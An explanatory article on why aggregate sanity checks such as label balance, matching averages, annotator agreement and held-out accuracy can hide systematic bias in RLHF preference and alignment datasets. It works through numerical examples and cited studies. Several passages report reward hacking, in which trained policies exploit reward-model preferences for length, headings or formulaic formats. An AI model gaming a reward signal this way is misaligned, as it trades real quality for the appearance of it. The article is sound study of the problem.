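# Why aggregate sanity checks can hide systematic bias in alignment datasets

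## What alignment datasets are and how a bias gets into them

An alignment dataset is a collection of text that developers use to train an AI system to behave in a desired way, or to test whether it does. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes one from the chip company NVIDIA. It contains 40,476 pairs of chatbot answers, each with a human verdict on which answer is better. On a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), the verdicts average −0.003, so neither position has an advantage. A scoring model trained on part of the data reached 82.4% accuracy on an outside test, well above earlier models. Yet in every subject area, the answers that annotators preferred had more bold text, headings and list items than the answers they turned down.

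Neither of the two reassuring figures reveals this. The average verdict concerns only the order in which the answers appeared. The outside test varies length and formatting between right and wrong answers, but its overall score averages pairs in which formatting favours the right answer with pairs in which it favours the wrong one. Both figures are aggregate checks, meaning single numbers computed over a whole dataset. A dataset can pass such checks and still contain a systematic bias, which is a consistent tilt towards something other than what its makers want the labels to record. Because the tilt is consistent, more data of the same kind does not average it out.

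### Three kinds of dataset

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected. To build their dataset, Wang and colleagues took prompts from public collections of chatbot conversations, generated responses with 17 language models, and asked three to five annotators per pair for a verdict and a short reason. They then averaged the three verdicts that agreed best. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example from PRISM, another preference dataset. A user asked who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and suggested checking a recent source. The annotator chose the Ramaphosa answer, which is correct but also longer and more cautious. The label alone doesn't show which of these qualities led to the choice.

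Datasets of example answers give a model one response per prompt to imitate. People or other models write the answers, and developers use them in supervised fine-tuning, further training that turns a general text predictor into something that answers questions. The dataset's makers endorse an answer by including it, so there is no separate label that could be wrong. A model trained on that answer can pick up its mannerisms as well as its substance.

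Benchmark questions are used to test models. Each comes with a correct answer, or with a correct and an incorrect answer that the model must tell apart. RM-Bench, the outside test in the NVIDIA case, pairs good answers written by a strong model with copies that have errors inserted, sometimes by changing a single word. People verified the results. Bias in a benchmark makes its scores inaccurate. If the training data has the same bias, the model will be worse for having learned it, but the benchmark will count that flaw as skill.

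### From preference pairs to a trained model

Developers seldom have enough annotators to judge every answer a model produces during training, so they build a substitute. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, r, for how good the response is. Its training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons:

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

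Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so whatever the two responses have in common cancels out. Any feature that regularly separates chosen responses from rejected ones can raise the score, whether or not it reflects quality.

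The reward model then guides the training of a policy, the language model that people will eventually use. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes the usual order. Developers fine-tune a language model on example answers, then train the reward model, and then have the policy write responses and train it to make the high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty on the policy's statistical distance from its starting point (the KL penalty) keeps it from changing too much.

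This last stage can amplify a small bias. In the English-language parts of the NVIDIA dataset, chosen answers are 9 to 19% longer than rejected ones. When Wang and colleagues trained a policy against a reward model built on those parts, the average length of its answers on one benchmark grew from 1,828 characters to 6,920, and the average number of headings rose from 0.7 to 6.6. They suspect that the policy exploited a preference for length that the reward model had learned from the data. A policy trained against the multilingual reward model, whose data had a length gap of only 3.6%, gave answers of about the same length as before. This is consistent with their explanation, though the two sets of data also differ in many other ways.

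### Random noise and systematic bias

A reward model can tolerate many annotator mistakes if they are random. Suppose that annotators judging on merit alone would choose the plainer of two answers 60% of the time, and that random errors then flip each label with probability ε. The plainer answer now wins at a rate of (1 − 2ε) × 0.60 + ε, which is 58% when ε is 0.1. The majority shrinks, but the plainer answer still wins more often for any ε below one half, so the reward model can learn the right order from enough labels.

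Now suppose that annotators instead add a constant bonus b to whichever answer is better formatted. The probability that they choose a plain answer over a formatted one becomes σ(Δq − b), where Δq is the plain answer's advantage in merit. If they would choose the plain answer 60% of the time on merit alone, Δq is 0.41. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) provides a basis for a plausible b. It examined 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a dataset used to train several well-known reward models. When only one of the two answers had list-style structure, that answer was the chosen one 65.5% of the time. If structured answers were on average no better than the others, that rate implies a b of 0.64 (if they were better, b is smaller). The plain answer's chance then drops to σ(−0.24), or 44%. Most labels now favor the worse answer, and adding more labels of the same kind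 will only reinforce the wrong order.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk state that independent errors centred on a stable preference average out as the dataset grows, but a persistent shift in one direction remains even when every annotator works alone.

In experiments, random label errors have done little damage to reward models, while a small amount of consistently biased data has had a large effect. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, swapped 10% of the labels at random in HH-RLHF, an early and widely used preference dataset, and the accuracy of the resulting reward models fell by 0.9 percentage points. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a reward model trained with 25% random label noise still scored 0.804 on RewardBench, where guessing scores 0.5. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, added pairs in which the version with a list always won. These pairs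 made up 0.7% of the dataset, yet the share of test pairs in which the reward model favoured the list rose from 51% to 77.5%. The studies measure different things, so their figures are not directly comparable, but the biased pairs were a much smaller share of the data than the random errors.

The harm from label errors depends on which pairs are mislabeled as well as how many. When Wu swapped 30% of the labels and confined the swaps to the closest pairs, the reward signal nearly vanished. The same number of swaps among clear-cut pairs left it largely intact.

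Annotators can disagree without either kind of error. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that people weigh accuracy, brevity and empathy differently, so disagreement in preference data can reflect real differences in what they value. An auditor who treats every minority judgment as noise will discard some of the preferences the dataset was meant to capture.

### Artifacts and shortcuts

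An artifact is a pattern, introduced when the data was made, that predicts the label without requiring the ability or value the label stands for. The term comes from Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, who studied pairs of sentences and found that the wording of one sentence was often enough to predict the label without seeing the other. They stress that artifacts do not make any particular example incorrect. The problem is how often a feature and a label occur together across the dataset, so a reviewer who reads a few hundred examples and finds every label correct has not ruled out an artifact.

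A shortcut is a rule that a model learns from an artifact in its training data and uses in place of the intended judgement. The size of an artifact is a poor guide to the strength of the shortcut. Of the four parts of the NVIDIA dataset, the multilingual part has the widest relative gap between chosen and rejected answers in both headings and bold text. Yet the reward model trained on it lost only 4.0 points of accuracy when formatting was added to the wrong answer in a test pair, compared with 7.5 points for the model trained on the English part. The multilingual data have smaller gaps in length and list items, which may be part of the reason.

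Shortcuts also raise a model's score on any test that shares the artifact. *SteerRM* (2026) presents a method for suppressing format signals inside a reward model. Applying it lowered accuracy by 5.1 points on the easy test pairs, where the correct response is usually also the better formatted one, so some of the earlier score had come from formatting.

### How bias gets in

The instructions given to annotators can bias a dataset. Wang and colleagues asked the annotators who judged code to consider whether it had enough comments, which would tend to favor longer answers. Chosen answers in the code subset are 19% longer than rejected ones, the widest gap of the four subsets. Instructions also determine what a label means. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that annotators for the Community Alignment dataset were told to follow their own opinion and disregard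 what the company or other people might value. The NVIDIA annotators instead worked from a ranked list of criteria, so "chosen" means something different in each dataset. Gururangan and colleagues also think it likely that the sample sentences in one set of guidelines primed the writers to reuse the same devices.

People who judge hundreds of answers for pay develop rules of thumb. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) analysed 10,000 pairs that two experts, two non-experts and the model GPT-4 Turbo had each judged. It scored how closely each annotator's choices followed a given trait, from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. For wordiness, the experts scored 0.30 and 0.32, the non-experts 0.37, and GPT-4 Turbo 0.38. The ranking was the same for structured formatting. The paper suggests that the higher scores may reflect simpler heuristics, but cautions that such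 correlations establish neither cause nor intent. The results do suggest that replacing people with an AI annotator would not solve the problem.

Asking annotators for written reasons is a weak safeguard against such habits. Wu had 50 people choose between chatbot answers and then, on 200 trials, showed them the answer they had rejected as though they had picked it. They failed to report the switch 91% of the time, and some defended the rejected answer with points from its text. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that stress shared by a group of annotators could also shift all their verdicts the same way. They have a plan for testing this hypothesis but no results yet.

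Bias can come from the models that wrote the responses. Most preference pairs compare answers from two different models. If the stronger model also uses more headings, headings will correlate with quality across the dataset, even if the annotators make no mistakes. Layout alone can sometimes reveal which answer is correct. In RewardBench's math questions, correct responses put the result in a typeset box, while incorrect ones put it after a heading.

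Datasets of example answers can inherit a model's habits directly. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to mention goblins and gremlins more and more often. A reward intended to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality gave higher scores to answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited. That personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses, but the habit spread beyond it, and a search of the fine-tuning data for a later model, GPT-5.5, found many examples containing the words. OpenAI describes a loop in which developers reuse a model's output as training data and so strengthen the habit. Users and staff noticed the problem by reading the models' answers, not because a test score had collapsed.

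Wang and colleagues filtered their annotations by discarding outlying verdicts, and then discarding any pair whose three closest verdicts were still more than two points apart. This removes careless work. But because the filter selects for agreement, it keeps a bias that most annotators share, such as a taste for bold text, and may discard the verdict of the one annotator who checked the facts and disagreed.

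**Merging sources.** Large datasets are often made by combining smaller ones with different annotators, prompts and conventions. One contractor supplied annotators for three parts of the NVIDIA dataset and another for the multilingual part, where verdicts cluster near a tie instead of at "better". Wang and colleagues suggest that the contractors may have trained their staff differently or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, but the data do not distinguish between these explanations. Merging can also hide a lean towards one answer position. The overall average is −0.003, but the code part averages −0.128, which is a lean towards the first answer, and the other three parts have small positive averages. These leans cancel almost exactly, though they are small compared with the spread of the verdicts.

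A merged dataset also inherits ordinary errors from its sources. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a dataset included in several later collections. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples. The bug went unnoticed for months after release, until someone inspected the data manually.

### The question an audit answers

Auditors check whether a label reflects what the dataset's makers want it to record or something correlated with it. They can't do this until somebody has written down what the label should record. The NVIDIA guidelines count readable formatting in an answer's favour, so some of the surplus of headings and bold text among the chosen answers is by design. But the guidelines give length almost no weight of its own, and they advise annotators who consider two answers tied to lean towards the shorter one. The chosen answers are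 still longer on average. This may be because they contain more relevant material, in which case the labels are sound, or because annotators took length for a sign of merit, and the averages would look the same in either case.

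## What label balance, matching averages and annotator agreement can show

With simple counts and averages, an auditor can find many crude faults in minutes, such as a file with two columns reversed or a test set from the wrong source. The auditor has to rule out such faults before asking whether annotators rewarded length or merit. Counts and averages are much weaker evidence about bias.

### Label balance

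A label balance check counts how often each label occurs. In preference data the label usually records a position (first answer or second), so if the developer has shuffled the answers, each position should win about half the time, give or take some chance variation. In 10,000 pairs the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 10,000), or half a percentage point, so a 52% share for the first answer is four standard errors above the expected 50% and needs an explanation. In 100 pairs the standard error is five points, so chance could easily produce a 52% share.

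Lopsided labels are sometimes caused by a bug. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 language models as judges, which pick the better of two answers in place of a human annotator. They report that a standard loading script for RewardBench, one of their benchmarks, puts every chosen answer first, so a judge that always picked the first answer would get a perfect score. Counting the labels reveals this, since all of them are "first". Norman and colleagues shuffled each pair before running their judges.

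Label balance also depends on when the developer shuffles the answers. If this happens before the annotators see them, a habit of picking the first answer leaves a surplus of "first" labels, but shuffling afterwards, while saving the file, removes that surplus. Balance also can't reveal that every label in a file is reversed, because reversing a 50/50 split gives another 50/50 split. To catch that, an auditor needs some pairs with an obvious right answer.

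When answer order is shuffled, an annotator who always picks the longer answer still produces balanced labels, because the longer answer comes first half the time. A dataset with a strong bias toward longer answers is as likely to pass the label balance check as one without it, so passing is not evidence for or against the bias.

Checking that the feature is balanced too doesn't help. Suppose the first answer wins in 5,000 of 10,000 pairs and is also the longer one in 5,000. With those totals fixed, the first answer could be both longer and chosen in anywhere from 0 to 5,000 pairs. Length and label are unrelated if that number is 2,500, but the longer answer always wins if it is 5,000. DataEval's *Dataset Bias and Coverage*, the documentation for a toolkit that checks image data, uses "balanced" in a stricter sense than equal counts, requiring the label to be statistically independent of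 recorded factors such as the weather or the type of sensor.

### Matching averages

Dataset makers also compare averages, such as the mean length of chosen and rejected answers, or of answers in the training and test splits. A large gap between splits strongly suggests a problem. If training answers average 180 words and test answers 320, the two probably come from different sources, or a script cut the training answers short. A match is less informative. If a developer splits a biased dataset at random, both parts will have the same bias and their averages will still agree.

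Averages can miss duplicates, since copying every row of a dataset leaves all its means unchanged. Finding duplicates requires counting repeated texts within and across splits. The data-annotation company Argilla trained its Notus model on UltraFeedback and reported a score on the benchmark TruthfulQA. Argilla acknowledges in its *Model Card for Notus 7B v1* that UltraFeedback contained prompts from TruthfulQA, so the score is probably inaccurate. Argilla didn't know about the overlap when it trained the model, and researchers at AllenAI later pointed it out.

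In 1973, the statistician Francis Anscombe showed that very different datasets can have nearly the same averages and other summary statistics. He built four datasets of eleven points each, all with a mean x of 9, a mean y of 7.50, closely matching variances, a correlation of 0.816 and a best-fitting line of y = 3 + 0.5x. When plotted, the first dataset is scattered loosely around that line, and the second follows a smooth curve. In the third, ten points lie on a different straight line, and one outlier pulls the fitted line away from them. In the fourth, ten points share a single x value, and the correlation depends entirely on the one distant point.

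Matejka and Fitzmaurice (2017), in *Same Stats, Different Graphs*, found a way to generate datasets that look different but share the same summary statistics. They started with the Datasaurus, a set of points that Alberto Cairo had arranged in the shape of a dinosaur. Their program nudged one random point at a time and kept the change if the means, standard deviations and correlation stayed the same to two decimal places and the point moved closer to a target shape, such as a circle. (Early on, it also accepted some moves away from the target to avoid getting stuck.) This produced 12 more datasets that looked very different but had the same means as the dinosaur (54.26 and 47.83) and the same correlation (−0.06). Choosing other statistics doesn't avoid the problem, because the method also worked with medians and quartiles.

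Developers can unintentionally do something similar to preference data. If they discard pairs until chosen and rejected answers have the same mean length, the match results from the discarding and is no longer much evidence about the annotators. The remaining pairs may still favour long answers on some prompts and short ones on others. Matejka and Fitzmaurice also built an example like this, in which the correlation is +0.81 across all the points but negative within every subset.

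### Opposite biases that cancel

A hypothetical dataset has 10,000 preference pairs, with the order of the answers shuffled so that the labels split 50/50. In every pair, one answer has 200 words and the other has 300. Half the prompts ask for facts and half ask for advice. Annotators choose the longer answer for 70% of the factual prompts and the shorter answer for 70% of the advice prompts.

| Prompts | Pairs | Longer answer chosen | Shorter answer chosen | Mean length, chosen minus rejected |
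|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 5,000 | 3,500 | 1,500 | +40 words |
| Advice | 5,000 | 1,500 | 3,500 | −40 words |
| All | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 words |

The +40 for factual prompts is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100, and reversing the signs gives −40 for advice prompts. Over the whole dataset, chosen and rejected answers both average 250 words, with a standard deviation of 50. The two sets of lengths are identical, with 5,000 short answers and 5,000 long ones in each, so even a full histogram would not reveal the bias. The rule "the longer answer wins" is right in 5,000 of 10,000 cases, which is no better than chance.

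A rule that picks the longer answer for factual questions and the shorter one for requests for advice is right 3,500 + 3,500 = 7,000 times, or 70%, even though it ignores the answers' content. A reward model that can distinguish these two types of prompt could learn this rule.

Mutual information, the measure of dependence that DataEval uses, gives the same result. It compares how often a label y and a factor value m occur together with how often they would if they were independent:

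I(Y; M) = Σ P(y, m) log [ P(y, m) / (P(y) P(m)) ]

In the example, the mutual information between the label and which answer is longer is 0, as it is between the label and the prompt type. Between the label and both factors jointly, it is 0.12 bits out of a possible 1. DataEval compares the label with one factor at a time, so neither factor would stand out. Its documentation does warn of a related problem, in which time of day has little association with the labels overall but a strong one with a rare class whose images were all taken at dawn.

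The 70% rule isn't necessarily a fault, since the dataset's makers may have wanted detailed factual answers and brief advice. But an auditor who sees only the pooled figures has no reason to ask whether they intended it.

Opposite biases can hide each other in a pooled figure even if they don't cancel exactly, and real ones seldom do. If annotators chose the shorter answer on 60% of the advice prompts instead of 70%, the pooled figure would be 55% in favour of longer answers, while the two-part rule would still score 65%. Pooling also misleads when biases run in the same direction but differ in strength. Findeis and colleagues found a preference for wordier answers in three datasets, but it was about twice as strong in one (0.34) as in another (0.16).

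Breaking the figures down by prompt type would expose the bias in the example, but only if someone thinks to do it. Opposite preferences can also cancel out within a prompt type. If half the annotators favoured long factual answers and half favoured short ones, the averages for factual prompts would show no bias either.

### Annotator agreement

Agreement looks like better evidence, because it concerns the annotators' judgements directly. In its simplest form it is the share of pairs on which two annotators choose the same answer. Some of that is luck, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa as well:

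κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each annotator assigned labels at random but in the same proportions as before. Kappa is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect. If two annotators agree on 90% of pairs and each picks the first answer half the time, p_e is 0.5 and kappa is 0.8. If they instead label answers safe or unsafe, and each calls 90% of them safe, p_e rises to 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and the same 90% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.44.

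The RewardBench loading fault also shows up in kappa. When every correct label is "first", a judge that picks the first answer 95% of the time has a p_o of 0.95, but its p_e is also 1 × 0.95, so its kappa is 0, as it is for every other judge, good or bad. Norman and colleagues measured kappas from 0.616 to 0.898 with the order shuffled.

Anyone who compares raw agreement with kappa should check that both cover the same items. On MT-Bench, another of their benchmarks, Norman and colleagues report raw agreement 34 to 41 points above kappa and attribute the gap to chance. But their raw figure excludes pairs that people called a tie. With the one-third chance rate they cite, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78, but they put it near 0.48. The treatment of ties probably explains much of the difference.

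Low agreement can reveal unclear instructions or careless work, and agreement far below chance with a trusted set of answers suggests reversed labels. Checking annotators against their own earlier answers can also reveal problems. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistent answers leaned in one direction, so they would not have averaged out.

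High agreement is harder to interpret, because annotators can agree by sharing a bias. For example, two annotators might ignore merit and each pick the longer answer 95% of the time, on pairs where length and merit are unrelated. They agree when both pick the longer answer or both pick the shorter one, which happens in 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of pairs. Since the order is random, p_e is 0.5 and kappa is 0.81, which most dataset makers would consider good. Yet the annotators pick the better answer only half the time. Kappa corrects for the agreement that random choice would produce, but not for agreement that comes from a shared habit. If stress shifts a whole team's verdicts, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect, quality control based on agreement will not remove that shift either.

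With AI annotators, a good deal of agreement consists of shared mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The test had 1,000 items that 100 people had each labelled, and the majority of those people set the right answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, where fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. They gave a unanimous verdict on 319 items, and it was wrong on 29 of them. Kohli converts the correlation between errors into an effective number of votes:

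n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, the panel is worth 2.18 independent votes. The items came from a collection made to study human disagreement, so the wrong answers are less clear-cut than in most tests. But a panel on RewardBench, where its accuracy was much higher, was worth only 2.0 votes.

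Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU. When two models both missed a question, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% for random picks among the three wrong options. More accurate models shared more errors. Some of this may come from faulty answer keys. In December 2025, the computer scientist Ehud Reiter put the faulty share of MMLU at around 10% in *Do a sanity check on your experiments*. When the key is wrong, two models that both give the correct answer are counted as making the same mistake. Such cases would make up a larger share of the recorded errors of more accurate models.

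Repeating the measurement doesn't distinguish a habit from a judgement either. Norman and colleagues ran their judges several times on the same pairs. The small model Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1 on MT-Bench, but it also had the strongest preference for one answer position. Only swapping the order of the answers revealed this preference. Some habits would go undetected even with a swap. Ghafouri and colleagues describe an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". This person answers sincerely and consistently, but their answers measure something other than what the dataset's makers intended.

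Agreement between a dataset and outside scoring models has the same weakness. *Helpful or Safe?* (2026) reports a test on 500 pairs from UltraFeedback. Two general-purpose reward models agreed with the dataset's choices 73.0% and 74.6% of the time, while a scorer trained to judge safety agreed only 45.2% of the time, barely below chance. Many of the prompts may not have involved safety. Still, the result suggests that the general-purpose models matched the labels partly because they weigh helpfulness and safety in a similar way, in which case their agreement is not fully independent confirmation.

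### Cheap checks and reading by hand

These checks are worth running because most take minutes and need no trained model. Passing them is little evidence that a dataset is unbiased, but a failure usually has few innocent explanations, and finding it before training takes less work than finding it afterwards. DataEval recommends checking how labels relate to recorded factors before training and before splitting the data, especially when the dataset merges several sources. Even matching results can be a warning sign: Reiter describes two systems whose identical scores led researchers to a bug in the code that prepared the systems' outputs.

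But Reiter's main advice is to look directly at some of the data, model output and evaluation results. He writes that an hour or two of this will uncover many problems, though not all. One of his PhD students was considering entering a research competition, so she read some of the training data and found that much of it made no sense. She and Reiter agreed that taking part wasn't worth her time.

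Staff at Argilla found the scoring error in UltraFeedback when they sorted the chosen answers by score and began reading from the top. GPT-4 had given each answer an overall score and a written critique, and some answers with the maximum score of 10 had highly negative critiques. In the GitHub issue *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score*, the Argilla developer dvsrepo (2023) reported on 27 November 2023 that the lowest scores, 1 or less, had been turned into high ones such as 10. After reading a few hundred answers with a 10, dvsrepo judged from the critiques that most of them were useless.

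Argilla narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples. Even if all of them had jumped from 1 to 10, the mean over the dataset's roughly 60,000 records would have risen by only about 0.3 points, and nobody knew what the mean should be. A colleague then used a sentiment classifier to rate how positive each critique was. With a score cut-off of 5, which left 62,670 records, score and sentiment had a correlation of 0.35, positive as expected. With a cut-off of 9, which left 9,964 records, the correlation was −0.60. The overall correlation looked normal even though some of the scores at the top of the scale, from which developers took their "chosen" answers, were inverted. The classifier also made errors, rating one plainly critical text 99% positive.

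About half of the preferences changed in Argilla's corrected version, too many for the bug's 2,000 faulty examples to be the main cause. Argilla also stopped using the overall score and ranked answers by their average rating for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. Both are plausible ways to summarise GPT-4's ratings of the same answers, but they often put different answers first, which an auditor would want to know even if there had been no bug.

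The rarer a fault is, the more rows someone has to read to find it. The chance of finding at least one faulty row among n random ones is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the share of faulty rows. If 3% are faulty, roughly the rate in UltraFeedback, 100 random rows will include at least one 95% of the time. If 0.5% are faulty, that chance drops to 39%. Sorting makes a fault much easier to find when it is concentrated at one end of a scale, as it was in UltraFeedback, so it makes sense to read the rows with the highest and lowest values of each field as well as a random sample. A tilt is harder to spot by reading. In the example of the factual and advice prompts, each label could seem sensible on its own, and a reader would have to tally lengths separately for each prompt type to notice the tilt.

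## Why equal held-out accuracy can hide different behaviour

Dataset makers often report held-out accuracy to show how well a model can learn from their data. They set aside a random part of the examples, train a model on the rest, and measure the share of the set-aside examples that it labels correctly. High held-out accuracy rules out a model that has only memorised its training examples, but two models with the same accuracy can still behave differently.

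A random split leaves the same artifacts in the training and held-out sets, so a model that has learned to pick the longer answer scores well on both.

### A worked example

Suppose a shortcut, such as picking the longer answer, gives the correct label in 80% of the pairs in a dataset. Model A relies on the shortcut. It is right in 90% of the pairs where the shortcut is correct, but in only 15% of the pairs where the shortcut is wrong. Model B ignores the shortcut and is right in 75% of the pairs in each group.

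| Test set | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Random split (shortcut right in 80% of pairs) | 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 15% = 75% | 75% |
| Balanced set (shortcut right in 50% of pairs) | 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 15% = 52.5% | 75% |

Model A's accuracy is 0.15 + 0.75s, where s is the share of pairs in which the shortcut is right. The two models tie only when s is 0.8. If the artifact were stronger and s were 0.9, Model A would score 82.5% and look like the better model. Always picking the longer answer scores 80% on the random split, five points more than Model B, so a developer who chose the top scorer would choose a rule based only on length.

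A larger test set would only measure the models' equal accuracy more precisely. Scoring the conflicting 20% of pairs separately would immediately reveal that Model A relies on a shortcut, but the auditor has to know which shortcut to look for.

### One hundred BERT models

The best-known demonstration comes from natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models were relying on a shortcut, predicting that a sentence follows from another whenever it reuses the same words. The shortcut fails in simple cases, since "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". But in MultiNLI, a large collection of such sentence pairs, they counted 2,158 training examples that support the shortcut and 261 that contradict it, so it is right 89% of the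 time where it applies. Even those 261 may not discourage it much, because in 133 of them only the first sentence contains a negation, and a model could handle these with a second shortcut about negation.

To test their suspicion, they built a challenge set called HANS from sentence templates. It covers three shortcuts, each a narrower version of the one before:

- **Lexical overlap:** the second sentence follows if all its words appear in the first.
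- **Subsequence:** it follows if it is an unbroken run of words from the first.
- **Constituent:** it follows if it is a complete grammatical unit of the first, such as a clause.

Each shortcut has 10,000 examples and gives the right answer in only half of them. Four models trained on MultiNLI were almost always correct on that half. On the other half, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

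McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, then asked whether this behaviour was stable. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model from Google, on MultiNLI 100 times. The runs used the same data and pretrained weights, and differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting weights of the final classification layer.

| Test examples | Lowest of 100 models | Highest | Mean |
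|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, held out | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| HANS, lexical overlap gives the wrong answer | 5% | 55% | 28% |
| HANS, subsequence gives the wrong answer | 1% | 14% | 5% |
| HANS, constituent gives the wrong answer | 3% | 24% | 13% |

On sentences that swap subject and object, like the one about the doctor and the lawyer, the models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. Held-out accuracy did not reveal this variation. Comparing the models' individual answers on MultiNLI would have revealed little more, since pairs of models agreed on 93.1% of the labels on average. McCoy and colleagues think that many different solutions fit the training data about equally well, and that small chance differences in training determine which one a model learns.

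An overall HANS score would also have hidden much of the spread. Lexical overlap examples where the shortcut is misleading make up a sixth of the set, so the 50-point range on those examples changes the overall score by only about eight points.

The table shows two different problems. The wide range on lexical overlap comes from chance, and retraining the model a few times would reveal it. All 100 models did badly on the other two shortcuts, probably because they learned the same bias from the training data. If an auditor retrains a model several times and gets consistent behaviour, the data may still be biased.

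These models are tiny by today's standards, and size made a difference even then. *Generalization in NLI* (2021), a follow-up that trained BERT models of different sizes several times each, reported that four smaller versions scored between 50% and 52% on HANS as a whole, while the largest reached 72% to 78%. The pretraining seed also matters. In *The MultiBERTs* (2021), accuracy on the examples with a misleading shortcut varied by nearly 20 points between seeds. We can infer little about current models from the exact ranges, but a random split still can't distinguish between solutions that differ only on examples the dataset seldom contains.

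### From test pairs to a policy's own responses

Reward models pose a further problem because the held-out pairs come from the dataset, while developers use the models to score responses written by the policy, which are unlike those pairs. Developers use these scores in two main ways. In best-of-N sampling, the policy generates N responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, leaving the policy unchanged. In reinforcement learning, developers use the scores to gradually update the policy, often with the PPO algorithm. Both methods favour responses with high scores, including scores that the reward model gives by mistake.

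Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, ran an experiment much like the one with 100 BERTs. At each of three sizes, they pretrained the language model T5 five times with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy into five reward models on the same data. On a Reddit summarisation task, the 25 largest reward models had a mean held-out accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 summaries, they disagreed more than half the time. Different picks could be equally good, but reward models from other pretraining runs scored the picks markedly lower than the model that had chosen them. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement.

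Averaging the scores of several reward models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. When all the models shared an error, the policy still exploited it, for example by overusing formulaic answer formats or writing overly long summaries.

A small shared error can have a large effect. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, start from a known formula for the ideal result of training with a KL penalty of strength λ:

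π(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/λ)

Here π_base(y | x) is the probability that the original policy gives response y to prompt x, and r is the response's score. If the reward model adds an undeserved bonus b to one response, the odds of that response against another rise by a factor of e^(b/λ). The Skywork pairs suggested a bonus of up to 0.64 for list-style structure. With λ = 1, that bonus almost doubles the odds, and with λ = 0.1, it multiplies them by about 600. Common training algorithms fall well short of the ideal result, so the factor of 600 is an illustration rather than a forecast. Held-out accuracy would not reveal the bonus if the test labels contain it too.

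Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the loss from using an imperfect reward model grows exponentially with the size of its errors and with 1/λ. They also prove that averaging many reward models removes this loss if their errors are unbiased, but not if the models share the same errors.

### How closely accuracy tracks the policy

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured the connection directly. They trained ten reward models on copies of a dataset with different shares of the labels flipped at random. Each model in turn played the part of the true judge, and the other nine served as imperfect substitutes for it. They then optimised a policy against each substitute and recorded what share of the achievable gain it obtained:

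(J(π) − J(π₀)) / (J(π*) − J(π₀))

A substitute reward model can be evaluated by optimising a policy against it and measuring the gain in the true judge's average score, as a share of the gain from optimising against the true judge directly. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this share for best-of-N sampling and 0.61 for PPO. More accurate reward models tended to produce better policies, but models with similar accuracy could still produce quite different ones. The reward models differed mainly in random label errors, which usually do less damage than systematic bias, so accuracy may be a poorer guide for real datasets.

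Their theoretical analysis helps explain why the type of error matters. Suppose that a reward model's score is true quality plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. Let d be the share of the variance in scores that comes from true quality. A response that scores one point above average is then d points better than average in truth, and accuracy fixes d exactly:

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√d)/π

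At 75% accuracy, half of any gain in score is real, and at 90% accuracy, 90% of it is. If all reward model errors followed this pattern, accuracy would be enough to tell how much of a gain is real.

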